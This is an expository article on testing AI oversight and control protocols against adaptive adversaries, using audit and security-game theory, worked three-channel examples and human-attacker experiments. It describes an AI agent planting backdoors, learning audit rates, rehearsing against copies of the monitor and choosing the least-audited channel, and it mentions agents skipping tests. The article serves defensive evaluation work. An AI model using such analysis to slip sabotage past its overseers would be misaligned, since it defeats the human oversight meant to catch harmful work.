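# Measuring AI oversight protocols against adaptive rather than scripted adversaries

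## Stating the test as a game between overseer and adversary

An oversight protocol is a rule for checking an AI system's work. It sets which work to review, how to review it, and what to do with the result, and it may leave some of these choices to chance. For example, a software company might have a coding agent that writes a few hundred changes a day. The company could have a smaller model score every change for signs of sabotage, send the twenty highest-scoring changes and ten changes picked at random to an engineer, and suspend the agent if the engineer finds a planted flaw. The overseer is whoever runs the protocol. The adversary is whoever tries to get harmful work through it, which in most of this research is the AI system itself.

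Research on such protocols falls into two areas, scalable oversight and AI control. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including debate, where two models argue against each other in front of a judge, and self-critique, where a model looks for flaws in its own answers. AI control research assumes that the model may be trying to subvert its overseers and looks for protocols that work even if it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, although control techniques had begun to be used on working agents. Because these protocols have been used so little in practice, claims about how well they work rest mostly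 on tests.

The usual test is scripted. Evaluators collect a fixed set of attacks without regard to the protocol under test, such as 200 code changes with planted backdoors. They mix these with honest changes, run the protocol and count the backdoors that get through. Neighbouring fields also use scripted tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that defences of language models are commonly tested on old collections of jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

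Researchers often test against scripted adversaries because a script takes few resources to run, gives the same test twice, and lets two laboratories compare their results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran its fixed attacks on 420 cases but its adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Comparability also matters because the field has many proposals and few common measures. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) responds to what it sees as the lack of a systematic way to compare protocols. It scores a protocol by how much better an agent does under it when telling the truth than when deceiving.

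A scripted test also gives a clear result when the protocol fails, but a pass is harder to interpret because a real adversary need not follow the script. An adaptive adversary chooses its attack after studying or querying the protocol. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how jailbreak attackers can revise their prompts after every failure and gradually learn where the boundaries lie, while a fixed defence does not change. Adding similar cases to the script does not help much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding even one failure, but an adversary searching for one might succeed. The tester wants to know how the protocol performs against an adversary that searches for failures, which can be described in terms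 of game theory.

### Three channels and one audit

Suppose an agent delivers its work in batches through three channels, A, B and C, and can slip bad work into one channel per batch. The overseer has time to audit one channel per batch. If the overseer audits the channel containing the bad work, the damage is 0. Otherwise, the damage is 10 in channel A, 6 in B and 4 in C.

| Overseer's loss | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
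|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Audit B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Audit C | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The set-up is old. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a defender who can audit one of *n* targets. Its leading example is a hospital checking which patient records its employees open. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the wider literature, in which inspectors have too few resources to look everywhere and inspectees want to hide something. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, with auditing capacity as the scarce resource.

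A strategy is a player's complete plan. Each player here has three simple plans, but in a realistic test a plan is a long document or a trained model. The overseer's plan covers the monitor's instructions, the threshold for calling in a human and the response to an alarm. The adversary's plan covers when to attack, how to disguise the attack and whether to pause after nearly being caught. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such plans. The overseer needs one because, if it always audits A, the adversary can attack in channel B unaudited and gain 6. The table assumes the game is zero-sum, meaning that every unit the overseer loses is a unit the adversary gains.

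Suppose the overseer audits A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because an attack on A does the most damage. An attack on channel *i* with damage $c_i$ succeeds whenever the overseer audits a different channel, so the expected loss is $c_i(1-p_i)$. This is 10 × 0.2 = 2 for A, 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 for B, and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for C. A test with a script that always attacks A, perhaps because its author also considered A the most dangerous channel, would therefore measure a loss of 2. The adversary's best response, the strategy that does the most damage against this fixed protocol, is to attack B, for an expected loss of 5.4.

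Could the overseer do better? Yes, by moving audits from A to B. As long as one channel is the most damaging to leave open, shifting a little probability towards it lowers the worst case, so the best protocol here makes all three attacks equally good. Call their common loss $v$. Then $1-p_i = v/c_i$ for each channel, and because the three audit probabilities sum to 1, the three probabilities of not auditing sum to 2:

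$$v\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)=2, \qquad v=\tfrac{120}{31}\approx 3.87.$$

The audit probabilities are 19/31 for A, 11/31 for B and 1/31 for C. The game value is 120/31, the lowest worst-case loss that any overseer strategy can achieve.

The adversary has a matching strategy, which is to attack A, B and C with probabilities 6/31, 10/31 and 15/31. The expected damage is then 120/31 whichever channel the overseer audits. The adversary most often attacks the channel where an attack does the least damage, because the overseer rarely audits it. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) recounts that John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and showed that such equilibria exist very generally. For finite two-player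 zero-sum games, John von Neumann had already proved in 1928 that the lowest limit the overseer can guarantee on expected damage equals the highest expected damage the adversary can guarantee.

### Worst-case loss, evaluation gap, exploitability and NashConv

Let $L(x,y)$ be the overseer's expected loss when the overseer plays $x$ and the adversary plays $y$, and let $s$ be the scripted adversary. One of the four measures below also requires the game value $v$.

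$$\text{Worst-case loss:}\quad W(x)=\max_y L(x,y)$$

$$\text{Evaluation gap:}\quad G(x,s)=W(x)-L(x,s)$$

$$\text{Exploitability:}\quad E(x)=W(x)-v,\qquad v=\min_{x'} W(x')$$

$$\text{NashConv:}\quad N(x,y)=\big[\max_{y'}L(x,y')-L(x,y)\big]+\big[L(x,y)-\min_{x'}L(x',y)\big]$$

For the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 protocol, the worst-case loss is 5.4, the evaluation gap is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4, and the exploitability is 5.4 − 120/31, about 1.53. The last two are easy to confuse because both subtract something from the worst-case loss. The evaluation gap is the amount by which the scripted test understated that loss, so a better script can shrink it even if the protocol stays the same. Exploitability compares the protocol with the best one available and doesn't depend on the script. If the overseer still has one audit per batch, a redesign can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by at most 1.53 per batch, rather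 than the 3.4 that the evaluation gap might suggest. The remaining 3.87 is unavoidable with only one audit.

A few other protocols in the same game show how freely the two can move apart. The script attacks A throughout.

| Audit probabilities (A, B, C) | Loss against script | Worst-case loss | Evaluation gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.13 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.53 |
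| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 19/31, 11/31, 1/31 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing evenly has no evaluation gap, because the script happens to be the best response to it, yet it is the worst of the four protocols. Conversely, an optimal protocol can have a gap. If damage in channel C were 2 instead of 4, the optimal overseer would ignore C and audit A and B with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, for a game value of 3.75. A script that always attacked C would then produce a loss of 2, which is a gap of 1.75 on a protocol with zero exploitability.

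The ranking is perhaps more worrying for anyone who uses scripted scores to choose between protocols. Against the script, always auditing A gets a perfect score, the 0.8 protocol comes second and the optimal protocol comes last. Ranking the three by worst-case loss reverses this order. A team that tuned its audit rates to the script would end up auditing only A.

Adding attacks to the script helps, but a gap remains if the tester averages over them. With equal numbers of attacks on A and B, the 0.8 protocol loses 3.7 on average, which leaves a gap of 1.7. Reporting the loss from the most damaging attack on the list would close the gap here, because the list now contains the adversary's best response. The tester can't count on that when the adversary has more than three options. In such games the tester has to search for a strong attack, and the loss from that attack is only a lower bound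 on $W(x)$, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on the true gap.

NashConv scores a pair of strategies by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When the 0.8 protocol is paired with the script, the adversary could gain 3.4 by moving to B and the overseer could gain 2 by auditing A every time, so NashConv is 5.4. The adversary's 3.4 is the evaluation gap. The 5.4 is also the sum of the overseer's exploitability, 1.53, and the adversary's shortfall, 3.87. The shortfall is the game value minus the 0 that a script on A yields once the overseer knows about it.

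That second split explains why researchers on large games like the measure. The game value cancels, so one can compute NashConv without knowing that value, given both best responses. Since neither shortfall can be negative, NashConv is an upper bound on the overseer's exploitability. This is useful in oversight, where nobody is likely to know the game value of a realistic protocol.

The literature uses "exploitability" in more than one valid sense, so a number is of little use without its definition. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) defines it for a single strategy, as the game value minus what the strategy earns against a best response. The definition used here is the same, with gains turned into losses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it for the pair of strategies, as NashConv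 divided by the number of players. Under that convention, the 0.8 protocol with its script has an exploitability of 2.7, not 1.53.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time.

### What the tester has to fix

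All these numbers depend on the rules of a particular game, which the tester sets. The equivalent in security research is the threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

What the adversary knows depends on its access to the model under attack, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the adversary has the architecture and the weights (the trained parameters). It can also watch internal states and compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would change the output. At the middle level, it can send any input and see the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, it sees only the finished text or verdict. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs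 Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level below these, with no knowledge and no direct access. A scripted adversary is in effect at this level.

An oversight protocol includes more than a model, so the list of what the adversary might know or see has to be longer. The adversary may or may not have the monitor's weights, see which of its submissions raised an alarm, or know the written rules (the audit rates, the reviewers' instructions and the threshold for suspension). These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale, since an agent could have read the rules in a company handbook without ever seeing a verdict, or the reverse. In the three-channel game the difference hardly matters, because an agent that watches twenty batches will see about sixteen audits of A and can estimate the audit rate from them. If the monitor is a copy of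 the agent's own model, the agent may also be able to guess verdicts fairly well by considering what it would flag.

Security analysts conventionally assume that the adversary knows the design. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if it fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. Shannon stated the assumption mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where the enemy knows the family of possible encipherments and the probability of each key, but not the key in use. He compared this with game theory, where the opponent is assumed to find out one's strategy.

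Shannon gave two reasons why it is not too pessimistic to assume that the adversary knows the system. First, the assumption is safe, and realistic in the long run, since one must expect any system to be found out eventually. Second, it is less restrictive than it looks, because real uncertainty about which system is in use can be treated as part of the key. Likewise, if the company switches unpredictably between two review procedures, the switching is part of its mixed strategy, and the adversary knows the odds of each procedure but not which one is in use today. Blocki and colleagues also think audits should provide security even when everyone knows how they work.

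The overseer may keep the random draw secret. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret if the adversary knows the distribution, and they ask that any secret be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying. In the three-channel game, an adversary that learns before each batch which channel the overseer will audit attacks the most damaging unaudited channel, and the 0.8 protocol loses 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 per batch. The overseer would then do best to audit A every time and lose 6, compared with 3.87 when the draw is secret. A test that gives the adversary the schedule as well as the audit rates therefore measures a different protocol, or at least one that leaks its schedule.

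An attack on a language model can take an enormous number of tries. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a widely used gradient-based method, needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). They deliberately give the adversary large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it holds out. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise argues that raising the time needed to find an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

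For oversight, this convention seems right for compute but doubtful for queries. An adversary that made a quarter of a million attempts against a live protocol could be caught on any of them, and in many protocols the first catch ends the game. Practising on a private copy of the protocol carries no such risk. The tester should therefore set separate limits for rehearsal and live attempts, and state what happens when the adversary is caught. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that a convincing threat model should grant the adversary the architecture, the training algorithm and some query access, which is a reasonable minimum for rehearsal, at least where the defence is a model.

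In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes how police at Los Angeles International Airport use this model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. Their program, ARMOR, computes randomised schedules on the assumption that attackers will watch them. An overseer who publishes audit rates and sticks to them is likewise a leader, committed to a mixed strategy. An overseer who could commit only to a fixed channel would again face a loss of 6.

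In a finite zero-sum game, the order of play makes no difference once both players can randomise. Korzhyk and colleagues note that Nash equilibrium, minimax and Stackelberg reasoning all give the same answer there. In other games the answers can differ. In one of their examples, the row player earns 1 in the only Nash equilibrium but 2.5 by publicly committing to a fair coin toss between two actions, one of which would be foolish in a simultaneous game. For a broad class of security games, they prove that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender need not know whether the attacker can observe its strategy. This guarantee no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets at once. An AI agent that submits hundreds of pieces of work a day may well be able to do that, so a tester of AI oversight should check that the result applies before relying on it.

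Lastly, the tester has to decide what counts as loss, which determines whether the game is zero-sum. The three-channel example counts only damage. A real overseer also uses up reviewers' time and delays honest work through false alarms. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give a small example of a fuller account, in which one model solves problems and a second, the auditor, checks its answers. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1.0 to the people in charge, a wrong answer caught 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a wrong answer missed −1.0. They treat the order of these values as more meaningful than their size. Even the order is open to dispute, since it ranks a caught error above an honest refusal to answer.

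Once costs of this kind enter, the overseer's loss is no longer the adversary's gain. An agent that wants its backdoor in production gets nothing out of an engineer's wasted afternoon. Agarwal and colleagues work out the equilibrium of a simple version in which both solver and auditor respond to rewards, and the result is not what one would guess. The solver behaves well with probability

$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},$$

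where the terms are the auditor's reward for a catch, the cost of an audit and the penalty for a false alarm. The solver's own punishment does not appear. It appears in the audit rate, $\Omega/(r_A-r_M)$, where $\Omega$ is the solver's temptation to misbehave and $r_A-r_M$ the difference between its reward for good behaviour and its punishment for bad. With a catch worth 5, an audit costing 1 and a false alarm costing 1, the solver misbehaves a third of the time. Doubling the punishment margin halves the number of audits and leaves the misbehaviour where it was. They add that this equilibrium is in general not one that training settles into, so the formula is a guide to incentives and no forecast of what two trained models will do.

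Outside zero-sum games, the equilibrium can also depend on how the attacker breaks ties. Korzhyk and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which considers benefit claims and loan applications, assumes the reverse. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Under that rule, an exactly optimal audit policy may not exist, though some policies come arbitrarily close to optimal. The pessimistic rule is the natural one for a safety test. The paper also separately analyzes audits with a price per audit and audits with a fixed budget.

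A fixed budget is the simpler choice for a tester who wants to keep the measures above. If every protocol gets the same number of audits and the same allowance of false alarms, only damage is left to compare, and the game can stay zero-sum. If audits and false alarms have to vary, the tester can still assume an adversary who wants to maximize the overseer's total loss, including time wasted on false alarms. This keeps the game zero-sum but overstates the threat. The tester can instead give the adversary its own aims, but then has to know what they are. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example where this matters, with three targets that attract the attacker equally but differ in their stakes for the defender. Minimizing the attacker's best payoff means covering each target a third of the time, while minimizing the defender's worst loss means covering them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

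## Choosing between a worst-case and a realistic adversary

The worst-case loss is the loss against an adversary that knows the protocol and always chooses the best attack against it. Many real attackers are less capable. A tester could instead model how attackers behave and measure the loss against that model, which can lead to a different choice of protocol. The best evidence on which approach to use comes from security games, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker picks one to attack. Researchers have used these games to schedule real patrols and have paid hundreds of people to attack the schedules.

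### Committing to a schedule in public

Several deployed systems treat the defender as a Stackelberg leader, including ARMOR, the program used at Los Angeles airport. Korzhyk and colleagues also describe IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) lists several more, including PROTECT for patrols in ports such as Boston and New York, and TRUSTS for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro.

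The attacker in a Stackelberg game needs to know only the defender's schedule. If both sides moved at once, the attacker would have to predict the schedule, which would require knowing how much the defender values each target. Korzhyk and colleagues find that assumption harder to justify in practice, but they accept that some attackers will not bother with surveillance, especially where officers work undercover.

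Their result that the best commitment is also a Nash strategy means that the defender often doesn't have to settle the matter. The proof uses a second game in which the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's are the negatives of the attacker's. In both games, the defender's Nash strategies are those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. The best commitment also does this if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers one terminal, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours.

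One of their examples shows what can happen without the condition. A single guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on 1 than on 2. If the attacker can watch, the defender should guard 3 and 4 half the time to keep target 1 attractive, and the defender earns 9.5. If the attacker can't watch, guarding 3 and 4 doesn't influence the attack. The guard then always protects 1 and 2, the attacker chooses 2, and the defender earns −2. An overseer of AI work would face the same complication if checking one part of a submission unavoidably meant checking another.

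### Attackers who make mistakes

All of this assumes that the attacker chooses well. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) argue in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* that schedules built on this assumption may fail against people who decide differently, and that such schedules do not exploit known human weaknesses. Kraus (2016) reports in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that a bargaining program playing its equilibrium strategy made selfish offers in the last round. People rejected most of these offers, and the program scored lower than people did. A program that had learned how people respond scored higher than both.

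How much the choice of adversary matters for a safety test depends on whether the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses by making a mistake, so the defender's loss against a careless attacker cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Designing for the worst case then at most misses a chance to exploit the attacker's mistakes. In other games, an attacker's mistake can also hurt the defender.

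*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The follower earns 1 from one action and 0.9 from the other, whatever the leader does. If the follower always takes the better action, the leader should choose its own second action, which earns it 1.1, over its first, which earns 0.9. But if the follower takes the worse action by mistake, the leader loses 99 with its second action and earns 100 with its first. An error rate of just over one in a thousand is enough to make the leader's first action the right choice. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if it tried to plant a subtle backdoor but wiped a database instead, which would gain it nothing and harm the company more.

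The standard model of an error-prone attacker is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. If $U_i$ is the attacker's expected gain from target $i$, the probability of an attack on $i$ is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the attacker is. At $\lambda=0$ the attacker picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its choice approaches a best response. At $\lambda=1$, an attack worth one unit more than another is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen.

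In the three-channel example, under the protocol that audits A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the adversary's expected gains are 2, 5.4 and 3.6. The formula then gives the following attack probabilities and losses.

| λ | Attack on A, B, C | Loss of the 0.8 protocol | Loss of the optimal protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.67 | 3.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.11, 0.63, 0.26 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
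| 1 | 0.03, 0.83, 0.14 | 5.06 | 3.87 |
| ∞ | 0, 1, 0 | 5.4 | 3.87 |

The optimal protocol makes all three attacks equally good, so it loses the same amount however well the adversary chooses. The 0.8 protocol does better only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.11, which is close to random choice. Even a random adversary causes a loss of 3.67, nearly twice the loss of 2 measured with the script, so the script was a poor stand-in for a weak adversary as well as a strong one.

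Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that put $\lambda$ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This range becomes 0.4 to 1.6 on the example's ten-point scale, and the 0.8 protocol would lose between 4.4 and 5.3. Nobody has shown that an AI agent errs at the same rate as these people, but the calculation suggests that fairly ordinary competence is enough to cause most of the worst-case loss.

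An overseer who was sure that $\lambda$ was 1 would do best to audit A 64 percent of the time, B 36 percent and C never. If $\lambda$ is 1, this lowers the loss from 3.87 to 3.84, but it raises the worst-case loss to 4. Knowing $\lambda$ helps very little here, though it can help far more in games that are not zero-sum.

### Experiments with human attackers

Yang and colleagues tested schedules in an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. Players saw eight gates, three of them guarded. They were shown the probability of a guard at each gate and the rewards and penalties for both sides, then chose a gate to attack. They received 50 cents for taking part and gained or lost a cent per point. There were 70 games, from seven sets of payoffs with ten schedules each, and between 80 and 91 people played each game.

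These games were not zero-sum, so the attacker's best option was not always the one that hurt the defender most. This let the researchers compare schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker with maximin schedules, which prepare for the most damaging attack. Schedules designed for quantal response did better on average than both. They significantly beat the maximin schedules in all seven sets of payoffs and the rational-attacker schedules in six. But maximin generally had the best result against the single most damaging player, and the rational-attacker schedules had one of the worst.

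Some players made choices that seemed hardly worth defending against. For example, about 10 percent attacked a gate that offered a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Two of the methods in the study allowed only for small mistakes, and they gave this gate at most a 5 percent chance of a guard. The defender lost 6 points each time a player attacked it while it was unguarded.

To use quantal response, a defender has to estimate $\lambda$, often from little data. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, avoid this with an algorithm called MATCH. It assumes that the attacker will choose its best target, $i^*$, but limits the harm if the attacker chooses some other target $j$:

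$$\gamma-U^d_j\;\le\;\beta\,\big(U^a_{i^*}-U^a_j\big).$$

The left side is how far the defender's payoff falls below the expected level $\gamma$, and the bracket on the right is how much the attacker loses by making the mistake. With $\beta=1$, the defender never loses more from a mistake than the attacker does. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the maximin guarantee, and a very large $\beta$ gives the ordinary Stackelberg schedule. In a zero-sum game the condition always holds, so MATCH changes the schedule only where mistakes can hurt both sides.

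With $\beta$ fixed at 1, Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a quantal-response schedule on 100 new sets of payoffs in the eight-gate game. MATCH did significantly better in 42, significantly worse in 6, and about equally well in the other 52. Across these sets, four older ones, and some follow-up tests, 363 people played 8,823 games. In 83 of the 100 new sets, the players' choices did not fit the quantal-response prediction.

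A bad estimate of $\lambda$ might have explained this, so the researchers re-estimated it separately for 15 sets of payoffs and ran those games again. MATCH still won 8 and lost none, but the 15 were drawn from its earlier wins, which biases the comparison in its favour. The estimates are more informative than the win count. They ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value of $\lambda$ learned in one game may be of little use for predicting play in the next, even for the same kind of player.

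Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of the players. Subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR) keeps the formula for $q_i$ but replaces the expected gain with a weighted sum,

$$\hat U_i=w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of a guard, $R_i$ the attacker's reward and $P_i$ its penalty, a negative number. A rational attacker would multiply payoffs by probabilities. SUQR assumes that people do something cruder and just add up what they see. From the choices of 33 players, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. By these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage put players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. SUQR's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51 percent of the test games, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal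 response.

They then compared a SUQR schedule with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs in each of four settings. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games in the study. The table counts only statistically significant wins.

| Attackers and game | SUQR wins | No clear difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Crowd workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
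| Crowd workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts, all current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, chose somewhat better than the crowd workers, with an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly. The SUQR schedule outscored the perfect-attacker schedule in all 22 of their games, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

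A good model of the attacker clearly helped here, but much of its advantage depended on having data from the relevant people and game. When the people or the game changed, the lead over MATCH shrank, though new weights restored it in the larger game. MATCH also became more competitive once Nguyen and colleagues gave it SUQR's utility function and used SUQR to choose $\beta$. The SUQR schedule won only 5 games to 3 against that version.

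Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, find no consensus on which model best describes people. Another model is anchoring, in which an attacker perceives probabilities as more even than they are, replacing a true probability $p$ over $n$ options with $(1-\delta)p+\delta/n$. Against the 0.8 protocol, an attacker with $\delta$ below 0.56 still attacks B, for a loss of 5.4. Above 0.56, it underestimates the audits of A so badly that it attacks A every time, as the script did, for a loss of 2. A tester could thus defend almost any number between 2 and 5.4 as the loss against a "realistic" adversary. Against the optimal protocol, each of these adversaries causes a loss of 3.87.

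### Patrols in the field

Delle Fave and colleagues tested game-theoretic patrol schedules on real offenders in the Los Angeles Metro, which had no ticket barriers and relied on sheriff's department patrols to catch people travelling without a ticket. The trial covered one line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers followed a game-theoretic schedule from an updated version of TRUSTS on 11 of the days and a uniformly random schedule on the other 10, without knowing which kind they had.

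The officers caught an average of 15.52 people per half hour with the game-theoretic schedule and 9.55 with the random one, a significant difference. They could ask for a new schedule when a location looked unpromising, which they did eight times with the random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones, so the officers' own judgement improved the random schedules somewhat.

The trial provides less evidence about adaptive attackers. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that patrols of at most two hours a day over 21 weekdays gave riders too little time to learn and respond to the schedule. The riders' habits were real, but in effect they were a fixed script. The trial also counted captures, and a schedule that deterred people well might catch fewer of them over several months.

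Counter-terrorism patrols are much harder to test in this way. Delle Fave and colleagues note that schedules at airports and ports are difficult to evaluate. Attacks there are so rare that a trial of similar length would probably record none. A fair comparison would also require the authorities to use a schedule they expected to be worse. Even on the Metro, the sheriff's department advised against trying fixed schedules, which had done badly in simulation. When the simulated officers abandoned their schedule after an interruption, a 5 percent chance of interruption raised fare evasion from 11.2 to 74.3 percent. Serious sabotage by AI systems is also too rare to count, but an AI company can at least stage attacks with the same kind of system it wants to oversee.

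Poaching lies between these cases. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that poachers attack often, put less effort into surveillance and leave more data behind than terrorists do. They describe a model called SHARP, which is based on the observation that after a success, attackers tend to return to similar targets in the next round, and after a failure, they tend to avoid them. SHARP scores each kind of target by successes minus failures, divided by the total number of attacks, and averages the score over past rounds.

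This is adaptation, but it falls well short of a best response. An attacker who follows the rule reacts only to their own results and may never work out the patrol schedule. A defender can exploit that if their model of the attacker is right. Before SHARP, SUQR weights estimated from the same kind of experiment implied that people preferred heavily guarded areas, when they actually attacked areas with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers had to change how the model treated probabilities to correct this.

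### Hedging between a model and the worst case

An overseer with some confidence in a model need not rely on it completely. In 2007, the poker researchers Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed restricted Nash responses as a compromise. They change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability $\alpha$ and can do anything it likes the rest of the time. They then solve the changed game. For an overseer with a modelled adversary $m$, this means choosing the protocol $x$ that minimises

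$$\alpha\,L(x,m)+(1-\alpha)\,W(x),$$

where $L(x,m)$ is the loss against the model and $W(x)$ the worst-case loss. At $\alpha=0$ this gives the optimal worst-case protocol, and at $\alpha=1$ the best response to the model. The overseer can read $\alpha$ as the chance that the adversary behaves as modelled instead of finding the best attack.

In the three-channel example, suppose the model is the original script, which always attacks A. As $\alpha$ rises, the solution moves through three protocols.

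| α | Audit probabilities (A, B, C) | Loss against script | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | 19/31, 11/31, 1/31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 0.19 to 0.375 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Above 0.375 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |

The middle protocol lowers the loss against the scripted adversary by 0.54 and raises the worst-case loss by only 0.13. Moving from the middle protocol to the last one lowers the scripted loss by another 3.33 but raises the worst-case loss by another 2. An overseer who thought the adversary was slightly more likely than not to find the best attack should still choose the last protocol, so a confident guess about the adversary can change which protocol is best.

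The method also identifies protocols that are bad by both measures. The 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 protocol loses 2 against the script and 5.4 in the worst case. Moving its audits of C to B leaves the loss against the script at 2 and cuts the worst-case loss to 4.8.

### Which adversary to use in a test

The choice should depend first on what the adversary can learn before it attacks. The people in these experiments knew the odds, but they had little practice and no way to search through thousands of plans. An AI agent that can rehearse against a copy of the protocol has an advantage over them, and developers may make it more capable with further training. A $\lambda$ estimated from its early attempts would then understate the later threat. If the adversary can rehearse like this, the tester should test against the worst case.

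Experiments with SUQR suggest that a behavioural model is most useful when it is fitted to data from the same attackers in much the same game. An AI company that replaces its models every few months would have to keep collecting new data, and it may have hardly any on serious sabotage. For common, less harmful behaviour, such as an agent skipping tests to finish a task sooner, a company could have thousands of recorded cases. A behavioural model of the agent's habits is then a sensible test adversary, and a restricted Nash response limits the damage if those habits change.

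An average over a varied group of attackers can also be a poor guide to a company's total loss when the attackers are AIs. Yang and colleagues averaged over dozens of people who made different choices, so one player's good attack had little effect on the average. A company might run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy finds the best attack, the others may well find it too.

The tester should check whether mistakes can hurt both sides. If the test counts only damage and the adversary wants to maximise it, no weaker adversary can cause more than the worst-case loss. If the adversary has other aims, its best response may not be the most harmful one. The tester should then also look for actions that would harm the adversary slightly and the overseer greatly, a comparison MATCH makes for every target.

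## Computing the worst case exactly in limit poker

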